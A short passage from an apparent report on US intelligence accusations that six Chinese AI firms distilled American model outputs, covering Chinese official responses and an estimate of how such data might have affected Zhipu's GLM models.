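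The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, according to AP's *China Stealing American AI?* (2026). Its commerce ministry, quoted in Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The US agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but object to its scale and to the use of proxies and shared accounts to get around the American companies' terms.

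If the accusation is right, it concerns only the latest GLM models. Zhipu compared GLM-5 with GPT-5.2, and reports on GLM-5.1 compared it with GPT-5.4, so data from GPT-5.5 can hardly have shaped either. "Billions of tokens" would also be a tiny fraction of the pre-training data, which was 23 trillion tokens for GLM-4.5. They could matter a great deal in SFT, where 2 billion tokens would supply 400,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each. Such data could have helped GLM-5.3 most, because its gains all came from post-training.
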